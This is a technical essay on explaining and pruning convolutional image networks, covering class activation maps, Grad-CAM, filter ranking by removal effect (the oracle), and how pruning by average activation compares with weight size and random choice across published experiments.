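Ten years later, plain class activation maps remained a reasonable baseline. In Oh and Noh's tests, a ResNet-50 with such maps got both the class and the location right on its first guess for 47.7% of ImageNet images. To improve on this, they trained a second linear layer to make a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class. This training penalized a shift common to all classes, which the original training did not. Maps from the new layer's weights raised the figure to 49.4%. For VGG-16 the gain was only 0.01 points.

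They also multiplied each image by its map and measured how far the network's confidence in its answer fell. With the new maps, the average drop for ResNet-50 shrank from 44% to 14% on bird photographs, but the drop for VGG-16 grew from 31% to 44% on car photographs. A more basic objection to the method as an explanation is that the original layer still makes the prediction, so a map built from the second layer's weights describes a different classifier. Subtracting one class's map from another's solves the common-shift problem without new weights.

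Localisation is an indirect test of an explanation, because a network may rely on the background, in which case a map that covers only the object would be wrong. Setpal and Liu describe a ResNet-50 fine-tuned on pictures that nearly always showed water birds by the water and land birds on land. Its accuracy fell from 98% to 41% when the birds appeared in the other setting, and by Setpal and Liu's measure, the background accounted for 46% of the prediction score on average.

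### Earlier layers and Grad-CAM

In earlier layers, no single weight links a filter to a class. An activation there feeds several filters of the next layer, each with its own weights, and their outputs pass through further ReLUs and convolutions. Raising the filter's activation in one part of the image may increase the cat score, while raising it in another part may lower the score, and these effects can change from one image to the next. The filter's activations can still be pooled, but there is no class weight to multiply the result by.

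Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, replaced the missing weight with an averaged gradient. The gradient of a class score with respect to an activation is the rate at which the score changes when that activation changes slightly. The usual training software can compute it for all activations in one backward pass. Grad-CAM averages it over all positions of a feature map:

α_k^c = (1 / HW) · Σ ∂S_c / ∂f_k(x, y)

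It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and sets negative values to zero:

L_c(x, y) = ReLU(Σ_k α_k^c · f_k(x, y))

In a network with a final GAP layer, this reproduces the class activation map. The score depends on f_k(x, y) only through the term w_k^c · f_k(x, y) / HW, so the gradient is w_k^c / HW at every position, and its average is the same. The constant factor 1/HW disappears when the map is rescaled for display, but the final ReLU changes the map by removing evidence against the class. In the example, the bottom right corner of the cat map would change from −1.2 to 0, and the mean would rise from 1.5 to 1.8, so it would no longer equal the class score.

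In an earlier layer, the gradient varies between positions, so positive and negative values can cancel when averaged. Suppose a filter has activations 3, 0, 0 and 0 at four positions, and the gradients there are 2, −2, 0 and 0. The average gradient is zero, so Grad-CAM gives the filter zero weight, although lowering its one active value by 0.1 would lower the class score by about 0.2. HiResCAM, from *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (2020), avoids this by multiplying gradient and activation at each position before summing. This filter then contributes 2 × 3 = 6 at the first position. Pruning methods use similar products of activation and gradient to score filters in any layer.

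Grad-CAM's main advantage is that it works on a finished network. On ImageNet, Selvaraju and colleagues applied it to an unmodified VGG-16. The localisation error on the first guess was 56.5%, compared with 57.2% for class activation maps from a VGG-16 rebuilt with GAP. With five guesses, the rebuilt network had a slightly lower error, 45.1% against 46.4%, but rebuilding had made it slightly less accurate at classification.

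Selvaraju and colleagues also compared the maps with the effect of covering patches of the image, which is closer to a removal test. On 2,510 photographs, they measured the rank correlation between a patch's value in the map and the change in score when they covered the patch. The correlations were weak, at 0.254 for Grad-CAM and 0.208 for class activation maps (1 is perfect agreement). This may be partly because covering a patch also changes activations elsewhere in the final maps. The experiment removed parts of the image rather than filters, so it does not test the weights α_k^c as a ranking of filters. Selvaraju and colleagues also found that the maps distinguished classes much less well in shallower layers of a ResNet.

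Grad-CAM also has the common shift problem, because it takes gradients of class scores. In *A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores*, Lerma and Lucas (2023) demonstrated this on VGG19, a slightly deeper relative of VGG-16. They summed the activations at the top left position of the last pooling layer, multiplied the sum by 10 and added the result to all 1,000 class scores. Every probability stayed the same, but Grad-CAM now highlighted the top left corner of the image, whether they asked about a football, a maze or a dog. Further training would not undo the change, since the loss does not depend on the added number.

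They recommend taking gradients of the probabilities instead, which left the maps intact. This works because the gradient of a probability already contains a comparison between classes:

∂P(c) / ∂f = P(c) · [∂S_c / ∂f − Σ P(d) · ∂S_d / ∂f]

The sum is the average gradient over all classes, weighted by class probability, and any shift common to all scores cancels. For filter A in the two-class network, the bracket is zero.

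### Ranking filters to explain a network

A map shows where the evidence is, but some researchers want a list of the filters that supplied it. Zhou and colleagues made such lists by sorting the last layer's filters by their weight for a class. For "living room", the top filters responded to sofas, tables and fireplaces. Such a list describes the class rather than one prediction, because the fireplace filter keeps its rank even when the photograph shows no fireplace. Zhou and colleagues didn't remove the listed filters to see whether the network stopped recognising living rooms.

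In *Understanding Convolutional Networks with APPLE*, Konam, Quah and colleagues (2017) ranked individual feature-map positions in layers 5 to 7 of a VGG-16 for a single image. Their four scores were the sum and variance of the activations in a small window around the position, and the sum and variance of the weights to the next layer. They never multiplied activations by weights. For each image, they took the five highest-ranked positions per layer, traced each back to the image patch that activated it, and had a second classifier label the patch as an eye, a paw and so on.

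On 360 pictures of polar bears, dogs and people, 93% of the patches chosen by activation sum contained part of the object, compared with 54% for positions chosen at random. All four scores did about equally well, which gives no reason to prefer activation to weight size. The result for labels was weaker, with 70% correct for patches chosen by activation sum and 61% for random ones. A strong response on the bear shows that the unit detects something there, but not that the network uses it to recognise bears. Filter A in the example could pass this test. Konam and colleagues did not remove any units, though they suggest covering the important patches and measuring the change in class score.

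A regression can take the place of the missing weights. Yang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Hybrid CNN-Interpreter*, trained an AlexNet and a ResNet to detect tumours in brain scans and connected each layer's output directly to the final classification step. They then predicted the resulting probability Y from the means of the layer's feature maps:

Y = b_0 + Σ b_k · F_k

They ranked filters by the coefficients b_k. In the last layer of a network with GAP, regressing the class score on the pooled activations would, with enough images, recover the known weights w_k^c. In earlier layers, the coefficients describe correlation, so a filter can have a high coefficient because it responds to the same scans as another filter that actually affects the score.

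The results are hard to rely on. The last stage of the ResNet has 2,048 filters, but Yang and colleagues trained on only about 1,450 scans, many of them rotated or flipped copies. With fewer scans than filters, many sets of coefficients fit the data equally well, and a penalty for large coefficients determines which set the regression selects. The printed procedure for extracting the means also subtracts each map's mean at the start and later adds 64. If the experiments followed it, every map would have had a mean of 64, apart from the effect of cutting off extreme values, and the means would have given the regression little information.

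Yang and colleagues also report that filters 20 and 31 had positive coefficients in most layers of the AlexNet. However, filter 20 in one convolutional layer has no special connection to filter 20 in the next, so the pattern has no obvious meaning. Yang and colleagues suggest that developers could delete filters with low importance, but they did not test the ranking by deleting any.

Ghosh, Bhattacharya and Basu Roy Chowdhury (2017), in *SIMILARnet*, removed filters, though not to test a ranking by activation. They trained a version of LeNet on handwritten digits, blocked each filter of the last convolutional layer in turn, and recorded the classification error e_k. They used the change from the original error E to weight the feature maps in a heat map. They meant to give more weight to filters whose removal raised the error more, but the printed formula bases the weight on E − e_k, which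 is lowest for those filters. The heat maps still picked out digits and letters in photographs, so a plausible heat map is weak evidence that its filter weights are right.

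## Checking a ranking by removing filters

A ranking of filters by average activation amounts to a prediction of how much worse the network would do without each one. Removing the filters one by one tests that prediction. The procedure has four steps:

1. Run a set of labelled images through the trained network and record the loss L.
2. Set the output of filter k to zero, leave everything else unchanged, run the same images again and record the new loss L_k.
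3. Restore the filter and repeat step 2 for the next one.
4. Rank the filters by the change L_k − L and compare this order with the order by average activation.

Molchanov and colleagues call the ranking by removal effect the oracle. Other criteria are needed only because the oracle takes so much computation. For VGG-16's 4,224 filters and the nearly 6,000 training images in the bird photograph dataset they used, the oracle takes about 25 million passes through the network, while average activation takes about 6,000.

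Suppose a layer has five filters and the loss of the intact network is 1.00:

| Filter | Loss without it | Change | Rank by absolute change | Average activation | Rank by average activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1.50 | +0.50 | 1 | 0.9 | 3 |
| Q | 1.20 | +0.20 | 2 | 1.4 | 2 |
| R | 0.90 | −0.10 | 3 | 2.0 | 1 |
| S | 1.04 | +0.04 | 4 | 0.5 | 4 |
| T | 1.01 | +0.01 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 |

Average activation puts the most important filter third, but it correctly identifies the two least important ones.

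### Choices that change the oracle

The network does better without filter R, so R is the least important of the five by signed change but the third most important by absolute change. Molchanov and colleagues compared the two rankings on a VGG-16 fine-tuned to recognise birds, deleting filters without retraining the network or updating the ranking as they went. Deleting the filters with the smallest absolute change kept training accuracy higher. This surprised them, because the signed ranking starts with deletions that each lower the loss. They attribute this to large changes in either direction, which accumulate and make the network unstable.

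A follow-up paper, *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues, 2019), supports the same conclusion. It defines importance as the squared change in loss, which ranks filters in the same order as the absolute change. Molchanov and colleagues also tested Optimal Brain Damage, an older method that estimates the change in loss from second derivatives. Its squared estimates had a correlation of 0.90 with the oracle on a ResNet-18, but pruning by its signed estimates, as the original method prescribes, worked poorly without fine-tuning.

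Accuracy can replace the loss as the measure of damage, but it is coarser. On 5,000 images it changes in steps of 0.02 percentage points, which means many filters in a large network would tie. If removing a filter lowers the probability of the correct class from 99% to 60%, the loss on that image rises from 0.01 to 0.51, while accuracy stays the same. In a very small network, accuracy is good enough. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes a digit classifier with only 20 units in its first hidden layer. Removing one of those units lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, and removing another lowered it by 1.4.

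The images should preferably be ones the network did not see in training. *Are the High-weight Neurons the Important Ones in Image Classification Neural Networks?* (2026) measures accuracy on a separate test set after each removal. Molchanov and colleagues used training images in 2016. Their bird classifier had a loss of only 0.0046 on these images, which corresponds to a typical probability of 99.5% for the correct species, but it classified only 72.2% of test images correctly. Their oracle therefore shows which filters matter for photographs the network has nearly memorised, and different filters may matter for new photographs.

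Too few images make the oracle unreliable. *Speeding up convolutional networks pruning with coarse ranking* (2019) reports a noticeable difference between two runs of the same ranking method, especially for VGG-16 on ImageNet, because the runs used the training images in different orders. That method estimates removal effects from gradients, but measured effects call for the same caution. Computing the oracle on two separate sets of images shows how closely the two resulting rankings agree, and a criterion is unlikely to agree with the oracle much more closely than that.

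A filter's output is usually replaced with zero because this corresponds to deleting the filter. The filter's mean output is a better choice if the engineer plans to add the lost constant to the next layer's biases, and the two values can produce different rankings. Safaai and colleagues also tried predicting the missing output from the eight most useful other channels in the layer. Among removals that raised the loss by more than 0.001, this reduced the damage in 84% of cases, and the median recovery was 69%. Much of the damage from setting a channel to zero therefore came from removing information that other channels still carried.

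In a network with batch normalization, removing a filter requires setting its channel to zero after the normalization step. If the filter's weights and bias are zero but batch normalization still runs, the channel outputs β − γμ/σ at every position. With γ = 1, β = 0, μ = −2 and σ = 1, the output is a constant 2, which passes through the ReLU. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* describes setting weights and biases to zero in a VGG-19 with batch normalization. Unless the experiment also changed the normalization step, some of the filters it was meant to remove still sent a nonzero constant to the next layer.

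### One filter at a time or several

Removing filters one at a time can underestimate the effect of removing several together. If two filters detect the same pattern, the network may still work without one of them but not without both. In the digit classifier, removing pairs of units did more damage than the sum of the effects of removing each unit alone.

Trying every combination of filters is possible only in tiny layers. In 2019, Molchanov and colleagues did this for the 16 filters in the first layer of a LeNet. They compared the best group of each size to remove with the group chosen by a greedy search, which removes the least important filter, measures all the remaining ones again and repeats. For small groups, the best combination was not significantly better than the greedy choice. On a ResNet-18, a ranking computed once and then left unchanged did clearly worse than one updated after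 each round of removals. However, updating the full oracle while removing 1,000 of VGG-16's filters one at a time would take 3.7 million evaluations of the network, each on the whole set of images.

*Composition of Saliency Metrics for Pruning with a Myopic Oracle* (Persand, Anderson and Gregg, 2020) reduces this cost by measuring only a few candidates at each step. The candidates are the lowest-ranked filters under each of five criteria, one of which is average activation. The procedure measures the signed change in loss for each candidate, removes the one with the lowest value, and repeats.

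They also pruned with each criterion alone, again without fine-tuning. This tests a ranking cumulatively, because each removal changes the network used for the next decision. The table gives the percentage of convolutional weights that each method removed before test accuracy fell by 5 points. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of small images in 10 and 100 classes, and NIN stands for Network in Network. The Taylor score uses activations and gradients to estimate the effect of removing a filter.

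| Network and images | Average activation | Weight size | Taylor score | Measuring 8 candidates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-10 | 6 | 5 | 2 | 10 |
| ResNet-20, CIFAR-100 | 2.6 | 1.7 | 2.3 | 3.4 |
| NIN, CIFAR-10 | 14 | 28 | 14 | 31 |
| NIN, CIFAR-100 | 38.1 | 40.7 | 38.2 | 39.8 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-10 | 37 | 49 | 49 | 53 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 22 | 45 | 47 | 57 |

No single criterion was best on every network. Average activation did slightly better than weight size and the Taylor score on ResNet-20, where every method could remove very little, but much worse than both on AlexNet with CIFAR-100. Measuring the candidates usually gave the best result, but weight size did slightly better on NIN with CIFAR-100, and the Taylor score did better on a small LeNet. These two exceptions contradict the paper's claim that measuring the candidates matched or beat the individual criteria on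 every network.

### Spearman's rank correlation

To express the agreement between a criterion and the oracle as one number, Molchanov and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. With d_i for the difference between filter i's two ranks and N for the number of filters, it is

S = 1 − 6 · Σ d_i² / [N · (N² − 1)]

It is 1 for identical orders, −1 for opposite orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. In the example of the five filters, the true ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 and average activation gives 3, 2, 1, 4, 5. The differences are 2, 0, 2, 0 and 0 (leaving out the signs), so their squares add up to 8, and

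S = 1 − 6 · 8 / (5 · 24) = 0.6

The choice between signed and absolute change can greatly affect the correlation. By signed change, the true ranks of P, Q, R, S and T are 1, 2, 5, 3 and 4. The squared differences then add up to 22, and the correlation falls to −0.1, although the network and the criterion are the same.

Rankings with the same correlation can also contain different kinds of error. A criterion that ranked the filters 1, 2, 5, 4, 3 would also have a correlation of 0.6, but pruning by it would delete R first, which changes the loss ten times as much as deleting T. Spearman's correlation weights errors at the top and bottom of the ranking equally, although those at the bottom matter more for pruning and those at the top matter more for explaining a network.

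Rank correlation also ignores the size of the effects. Pearson's correlation, which compares the values themselves, can give a different result. *RePr* (2018) reports a Pearson correlation of 0.38 between the oracle and its own criterion, which is based on how much filters overlap, but a rank correlation of 0.58. It considers the ranks more meaningful for choosing which filters to delete. When most filters have almost no effect, however, their order in the oracle may be largely noise, and disagreement about it matters little.

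### Average activation against the oracle

In their main experiment, Molchanov and colleagues removed each filter of the bird classifier, one at a time. Many removals hardly changed the loss, and a few raised it substantially. The typical filter was more important in early layers than in late ones, but every layer had some filters that ranked high across the whole network and some that ranked low.

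They then compared several criteria with the absolute change in loss on this network and four others. The networks for Birds-200 (200 bird species) and Flowers-102 (102 kinds of flowers) were pretrained on ImageNet and then fine-tuned. The table gives the Spearman correlation within each layer, averaged over the layers. When filters are ranked by their share of zeros, those with fewer zeros count as more important.

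| Network and task | Average activation | Share of zeros | Weight size | Taylor score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Birds-200 | 0.56 | 0.35 | 0.27 | 0.73 |
| VGG-16, Flowers-102 | 0.51 | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.60 |
| AlexNet, Birds-200 | 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.81 |
| AlexNet, Flowers-102 | 0.65 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.77 |
| AlexNet, ImageNet | 0.09 | −0.06 | 0.57 | 0.58 |

On the four fine-tuned networks, average activation matched the oracle better than the share of zeros and much better than weight size, but not as well as the Taylor score. The standard deviation within the map did about as well as the mean, with correlations from 0.47 to 0.67. On ImageNet, average activation was nearly useless, while weight size did almost as well as the Taylor score.

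Pruning the lowest-scoring tenth of filters can also remove some from the more important half of the layer. If a criterion and the removal effect followed a bivariate normal distribution, these would make up roughly 11% of the pruned filters at a correlation of 0.56 and 43% at a correlation of 0.09, compared with 50% if filters were chosen at random.

The correlations also varied between layers, which the averages don't show. In VGG-16 on Birds-200, the correlation for average activation ran from 0.41 in the sixth convolutional layer to 0.77 in the thirteenth and last, where it equalled that of the Taylor score. The correlation for the share of zeros ranged from 0.10 to 0.65 and was also highest in the last layer. On this network, at least, high average activation was a better sign of importance just before the classifier than in the middle of the network.

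Across all layers of the same network, the correlation for average activation was 0.35 with raw values, 0.64 after ℓ2 normalisation, 0.63 after ℓ1 normalisation and 0.52 after min-max normalisation. On ImageNet, ℓ2 normalisation raised this correlation only from 0.00 to 0.10 and lowered the correlation for weight size from 0.67 to 0.44, so ℓ2 normalisation can discard useful differences between layers.

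### Why the proxy failed on ImageNet

Molchanov and colleagues do not explain why average activation did so much better on the fine-tuned networks. Noise in the ImageNet oracle, which they computed from 5,000 images, is unlikely to be the main reason, because it would have lowered the correlations of all criteria, yet weight size and the Taylor score reached 0.57 and 0.58 against the same oracle.

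One possible explanation is that the fine-tuned networks contained many filters left over from ImageNet training. A network trained on ImageNet has filters for cars, furniture and buildings, which seldom respond to close-up photographs of birds. These filters have low averages and removing them has little effect, so average activation ranks them correctly. On ImageNet itself, they matter for classification even if their averages are low. The results for weight size are consistent with this explanation. If fine-tuning changed the weights only a little, their size would still mostly reflect a filter's importance for ImageNet. That would explain why weight size did well on ImageNet and poorly on birds and flowers.

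Molchanov and colleagues provide further indirect support. Among the 10% of filters with the lowest Taylor scores in the bird classifier, the score followed activation much more closely than it followed the gradient. So at the bottom of the ranking, where leftover filters would be, low activation was a fairly good sign of a low estimated effect.

The nearly perfect fit to the bird training images suggests another possible explanation. When the network is almost certain of every answer, the loss has little room to fall, so removing a filter with high activations, which disturbs the network strongly, will mostly raise it. AlexNet makes many mistakes on ImageNet, so removing such a filter may correct some answers while spoiling others, which can leave the average loss almost unchanged. Repeating the bird experiment on test images would help to distinguish the two explanations. If the correlation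 for average activation fell sharply, the memorised training images would be the likelier cause.

Either way, the contrast is based on a single ImageNet network from 2012. The table has no figures for VGG-16 on ImageNet or for any network with batch normalization.

### Tests on newer networks

In their 2019 paper, Molchanov and colleagues repeated the oracle experiment on three ImageNet networks with batch normalization, but left out average activation. The table gives Spearman's correlation within layers. The later Taylor score uses gradients measured just after batch normalization.

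| Network | Weight size | Scale γ | Taylor score of 2016 | Taylor score of 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 0.65 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.87 |
| VGG11 | 0.60 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.97 |
| DenseNet-201 | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.85 |

The γ column is the closest of these results to a test of average activation, because the data-free estimate of average activation is calculated from γ and β. The agreement was modest, and including β could raise or lower it. The 2016 figures may not hold for newer designs, since the older Taylor score's correlation with the oracle was between 0.70 and 0.78 after normalisation on the four fine-tuned networks of 2016, but only 0.29 across all layers of ResNet-101.

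Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, ran a similar test on the first convolutional layer and the next three blocks of a ResNet-32. Within layers, the correlation was 0.27 on CIFAR-100 and 0.29 on CIFAR-10 for weight size, and 0.29 and 0.41 for the Taylor score. Their own method, which adds second derivatives, reached 0.44 and 0.42. Normalisation again had a large effect across layers. On CIFAR-100, ℓ2 normalisation raised the correlation for weight size from −0.25 to 0.43.

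In 2026, Safaai and colleagues removed 2,720 channels, one at a time, from a ResNet-18, a VGG-16 with batch normalization and a MobileNetV2, all trained on CIFAR-100. Their scores agreed weakly with the measured damage, though agreement rose from 0.125 to 0.171 when they accounted for whether a small group of other channels could reproduce the removed one.

None of these experiments ranks filters by average activation. A limited search of preprints from 2025 and 2026 found none that repeats the 2016 comparison with average activation included, so it remains unknown how well this ranking agrees with the oracle on current convolutional networks.

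### When retraining follows

Feng, Tao and Wang (2024), in *Is Oracle Pruning the True Oracle?*, tested whether the damage that the oracle measures predicts accuracy after retraining. They removed randomly chosen groups of filters, usually half of each layer, recorded the training loss, retrained the network and measured test accuracy. If the oracle predicted accuracy well, networks with lower loss before retraining would tend to have higher accuracy afterwards, and Kendall's τ between the two would be clearly negative.

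A tiny digit classifier was small enough to test every combination of removed filters. With two of the ten first-layer filters removed, the rank correlation τ between loss before retraining and accuracy afterward was −0.60, as expected. With eight removed, it was +0.24. Larger networks showed little relation: τ was 0.02 for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-10, 0.01 for VGG-19 on CIFAR-100 and 0.19 for ResNet-18 on ImageNet. For VGG-19, 71% of the random selections ended with higher accuracy than the selection with the lowest loss before retraining.

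Removing half of every layer is much harsher than removing one filter, and the damage may be so severe in every case that differences between selections mean little. The results therefore do not show that single removals are uninformative, only that a high correlation with the oracle does not guarantee a good pruned network after retraining. Feng and colleagues found that the loss predicted final accuracy much better after a small part of the usual retraining. An engineer who plans to retrain could therefore compare a few candidate selections after a short period of training instead of immediately after the removal.

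## Pruning the filters with the lowest average activation

An engineer who prunes by average activation deletes the filters with the lowest averages and then trains the remaining network to win back the lost accuracy. Mittal and colleagues describe a general procedure that most filter pruning methods follow, with only the score changing from one method to the next:

1. Choose a layer and score its filters, in this case by their average activation over a set of images.
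2. Sort the filters and mark the m lowest.
3. Delete the marked filters. In the next layer, delete the part of every filter that received their feature maps.
4. Fine-tune the smaller network.
5. Move to another layer, or start a new round, until the network is small enough or its accuracy has fallen too far.

The removal effect measures the damage that fine-tuning has to repair in step 4.

### What a deleted filter saves

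Suppose a layer receives 64 feature maps and has 128 filters of 3 × 3 × 64 = 576 weights each. The next layer has 256 filters of 3 × 3 × 128 = 1,152 weights each. Deleting 32 filters from the first layer removes 32 × 576 = 18,432 weights. It also removes 32 × 9 = 288 weights from each of the 256 filters in the next layer, or 73,728 in total. Both layers shrink by a quarter, but the second loses four times as many weights as the first.

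Li, Kadav and colleagues (2016), in *Pruning Filters for Efficient ConvNets*, give the number of multiplications in a convolutional layer as

n_in · n_out · k² · H · W

where n_in is the number of incoming maps, n_out the number of filters, k the width of a filter, and H and W the height and width of the output maps. Halving the filters in every layer halves both n_in and n_out, so it leaves a quarter of the multiplications.

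Removing whole filters leaves an ordinary, smaller network that runs on standard software. Deleting individual weights leaves zeros scattered through the weight matrices, and the network is then hard to speed up without special software. The percentage of time saved can differ from the percentage of operations saved. In Li and colleagues' tests, a pruned VGG-16 for CIFAR-10 needed 34% fewer operations and 41% less time. Luo and Wu cut the operations of a VGG-16 for ImageNet by a factor of about 3.3, but the time to classify a batch of 50 images fell only by a factor of 2.5, from 863 to 349 milliseconds.

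Saving memory and saving time can also require pruning different layers. In the original VGG-16, the fully connected layers hold about 90% of the weights but account for less than 1% of the operations, so pruning them shrinks the file most but barely speeds up the network. Making the network faster requires pruning the convolutional layers.

The score does not determine how many filters to remove from each layer. Li and colleagues pruned each layer on its own by increasing amounts and measured the accuracy each time. In their VGG-16 for CIFAR-10, they could remove at least 60% of the filters from any one of the 512-filter layers without reducing accuracy, even before retraining. They then pruned the sensitive layers lightly or not at all.

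### One pass or several rounds

One-shot pruning deletes all the unwanted filters at once and fine-tunes afterwards. Iterative pruning alternates between deleting and fine-tuning, so the remaining filters can adapt before the next deletion.

Luo and Wu compared pruning VGG-16 layer by layer with pruning it in one pass. Both times, they deleted half the filters in each of the first ten convolutional layers, choosing those whose pooled activations had the lowest entropy, which measures how much the activations vary between images. When they pruned layer by layer, they fine-tuned for one or two epochs (passes through the training images) after each layer and for 12 after the last, and the network reached 69.12% accuracy on ImageNet. When they pruned in one pass and fine-tuned for the same number of epochs, it reached only 58.82%.

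They blame the poor one-shot result of 58.82% on deleting too many filters at once. But a network of the same reduced size that they trained from random weights reached 67.00%, so the fine-tuning may have been too short or its learning rate too low.

Hu and colleagues also warn that pruning too much at once does damage that retraining cannot repair, but their own VGG-16 recovered after they pruned its last six convolutional layers and two fully connected layers together by share of zeros. Accuracy fell from 68.36% to 25.96% after pruning, then rose to 69.55% with retraining. Recovery took more than 10,000 training steps, compared with fewer than 5,000 when they pruned only two layers.

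Fine-tuning for longer between deletions does not necessarily improve accuracy. When Luo and Wu pruned the last three convolutional layers one after another, fine-tuning for 12 epochs after each layer gave a final accuracy of 69.81%, while fine-tuning for one epoch after each of the first two and 12 after the last gave 70.09%. They suggest that training to completion after every deletion traps the network in a poor solution, although a gap of 0.28 points in a single run could easily be chance.

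### Scoring before or during pruning

Filters can all be scored in the original network, or each layer can be scored after the preceding deletions have been made. *Bonsai* (Bingham and Helmich, 2026) calls the first approach static and the second progressive. Static scoring is faster, but it doesn't account for how a filter's contribution can change as other filters are removed.

For average activation, the difference between the two approaches depends on the direction of pruning. A filter's activations depend only on earlier layers, so pruning from the last layer to the first, without fine-tuning in between, doesn't change the averages in the layers still to be pruned. Both approaches then give the same ranking. Luo and Wu used this order in their one-shot experiment.

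Deleting a filter can considerably change the average activations in later layers. Suppose a filter subtracts one incoming map from another, and on a certain image the subtracted map is 2 everywhere and the other is 3. The filter outputs 1. If the engineer deletes the filter that produced the subtracted map, the output rises to 3 and the later filter moves up the ranking, although its weights on the remaining map have not changed. Fine-tuning between rounds also changes the averages, whatever the pruning order.

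Weight size has a similar problem, because some of a filter's weights may belong to incoming maps that no longer exist. Li and colleagues found that leaving these weights out gave higher accuracy than counting them, especially when they pruned many filters.

### Residual connections

In AlexNet or VGG-16, an engineer can delete any filter. ResNets are more restrictive because each block adds its input to its output, channel by channel. If a block receives 64 maps and its last convolution produces 64, the block adds input map 17 to output map 17. Deleting filter 17 from the last convolution alone would leave input map 17 with no matching output map.

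Li and colleagues therefore mainly pruned the first convolution in each two-layer block, whose maps stay inside the block. To prune the second, they had to delete the same channels from the shortcut that carries the input around the block. They chose those channels by the weights of the shortcut's filters, because they considered the shortcut's maps more important than the second convolution's maps, which are added to them.

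On a ResNet-34 for ImageNet, this second option raised the error more for each operation saved. Pruning only first convolutions saved 24.2% of the operations and raised the error from 26.77% to 27.83%. Pruning the second convolutions and shortcuts in one part of the network saved 7.5% and raised the error to 27.52%, which is about 70% of the increase for less than a third of the saving.

Average activation is also harder to use in residual networks, where several blocks add their outputs to the same channel. Each block's filter for that channel has its own average, so the engineer needs a rule for combining the averages into one score. Luo and Wu avoided this problem in ResNet-50, which has three convolutions per block, by pruning only the middle one. Deleting a quarter of its filters barely changed accuracy, from 72.88% to 72.89%, while deleting half reduced it to 70.84%.

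### Pruned networks that beat the original

Hu and colleagues began by observing that 631 units in VGG-16 output zero more than 90% of the time. That is about 5% of the 12,416 units they counted, which are the convolutional filters and the units of two fully connected layers. At least 164 of the 631 must be in the last convolutional layer, because its 512 filters could not otherwise average 93% zeros.

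They pruned this layer and the first fully connected layer in six rounds. The table gives the accuracy on ImageNet's validation images.

| Filters left | Fully connected units left | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 4,096 | 68.36% | not fine-tuned |
| 488 | 3,477 | 64.09% | 71.17% |
| 451 | 2,937 | 66.77% | 71.08% |
| 430 | 2,479 | 68.67% | 71.06% |
| 420 | 2,121 | 69.53% | 71.05% |
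| 400 | 1,787 | 68.58% | 70.64% |
| 390 | 1,513 | 69.29% | 70.44% |

The final network had 2.59 times fewer weights than the original and was about two points more accurate. Hu and colleagues suggest that the smaller network overfits less and that its inherited weights give training a good starting point.

However, the entire gain came in the first round, and accuracy fell slightly in each of the next five. If deleting units improved the network, further deletions should have helped too, at least for a while. A simpler explanation is that the original VGG-16 would also have improved with more training. Hu and colleagues did not fine-tune the unpruned network, so they could not separate the effect of pruning from the effect of extra training.

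Luo and Wu's results fit the simpler explanation. Their VGG-16 also started at 68.36%. It reached 70.49% after they pruned its last convolutional layer and fine-tuned for 12 epochs, then fell to 70.33% and 69.81% as they pruned two more layers. If fine-tuning alone adds about two points, the 69.12% from their main experiment is a loss of roughly one to two points rather than a gain of 0.76. That would still be a small loss for removing half the filters in ten layers.

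Hu and colleagues ruled out another explanation, that the pruned network benefited from being tested on the same validation images they had used to choose the units. When they used a sample of training images instead, they selected more than 95% of the same units. On separate test images, the share of photographs whose correct class was missing from the top five predictions fell from 13.02% to 10.02% in one of their pruned networks.

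Their experiment provides more evidence about fully connected units than about filters, because the six rounds removed 63% of the fully connected units but only 24% of the filters in one of 13 convolutional layers. A test on LeNet, a small digit classifier, also raises doubts about treating zeros as a sign of surplus units. Its first fully connected layer had 500 units, with a mean share of zeros of 52%. When they trained a network from random weights with only 303 units in that layer, the share was 55%. If a high share of zeros meant that a layer was too large, the much smaller layer should have had a lower share.

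### Average activation against weight size

Li and colleagues compared activation statistics with the ℓ1 norm of a filter, the sum of the absolute values of its weights. They used a VGG-16 with batch normalization, trained on CIFAR-10, and pruned one layer at a time. They computed the activation statistics from all 50,000 training images.

Deleting the filters with the smallest weights preserved accuracy better than deleting those with the lowest mean activation. It also worked better than using two measures of overall activation size or a measure of how much that size varied between images. Only the standard deviation within each feature map did as well as weight size or better, until about 60% of a layer's filters had been deleted. After that, accuracy dropped quickly, especially in the first three layers.

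Li and colleagues measured activations directly after the convolution, before batch normalization and the ReLU. This put the mean at a disadvantage, because positive and negative values cancel when averaged. They do not cancel in the standard deviation, which may be why it did so much better. The experiment therefore does not show how weight size compares with the average activation after the ReLU.

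A filter's scale before batch normalization is arbitrary, which makes both weight size and these activation statistics less reliable measures of importance. Weight size still worked well, perhaps because all filters in a layer go through the same training and their scales do not drift far apart.

Li and colleagues also tried deleting the filters with the largest weights first, and accuracy fell much faster than when they deleted those with the smallest. Ranking by average activation needs the same test. If deleting the filters with the highest averages lowered accuracy no more than deleting those with the lowest, the ranking would be useless for pruning.

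### Average activation against random choice

The results so far don't show whether average activation, the share of zeros or entropy selects better filters than chance. Mittal and colleagues tested this on a VGG-16 trained to 69% accuracy on ImageNet. They pruned 25%, 50% or 75% of the filters in each of the first 11 convolutional layers, working backwards, and fine-tuned for one epoch after each layer. They then fine-tuned the whole network for 12 epochs on a tenth of the training images. For 50% pruning, they repeated the final step with all the training images.

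| Criterion | 25% pruned | 50% pruned | 75% pruned | 50% pruned, all images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 65.0 | 56.9 | 41.5 | 67.01 |
| Average activation | 65.2 | 57.0 | 40.9 | 66.62 |
| Share of zeros | 64.7 | 56.4 | 42.2 | 67.06 |
| Entropy | 64.1 | 54.9 | 40.5 | 66.35 |
| Entropy × average activation | 63.7 | 55.0 | 40.1 | 66.25 |
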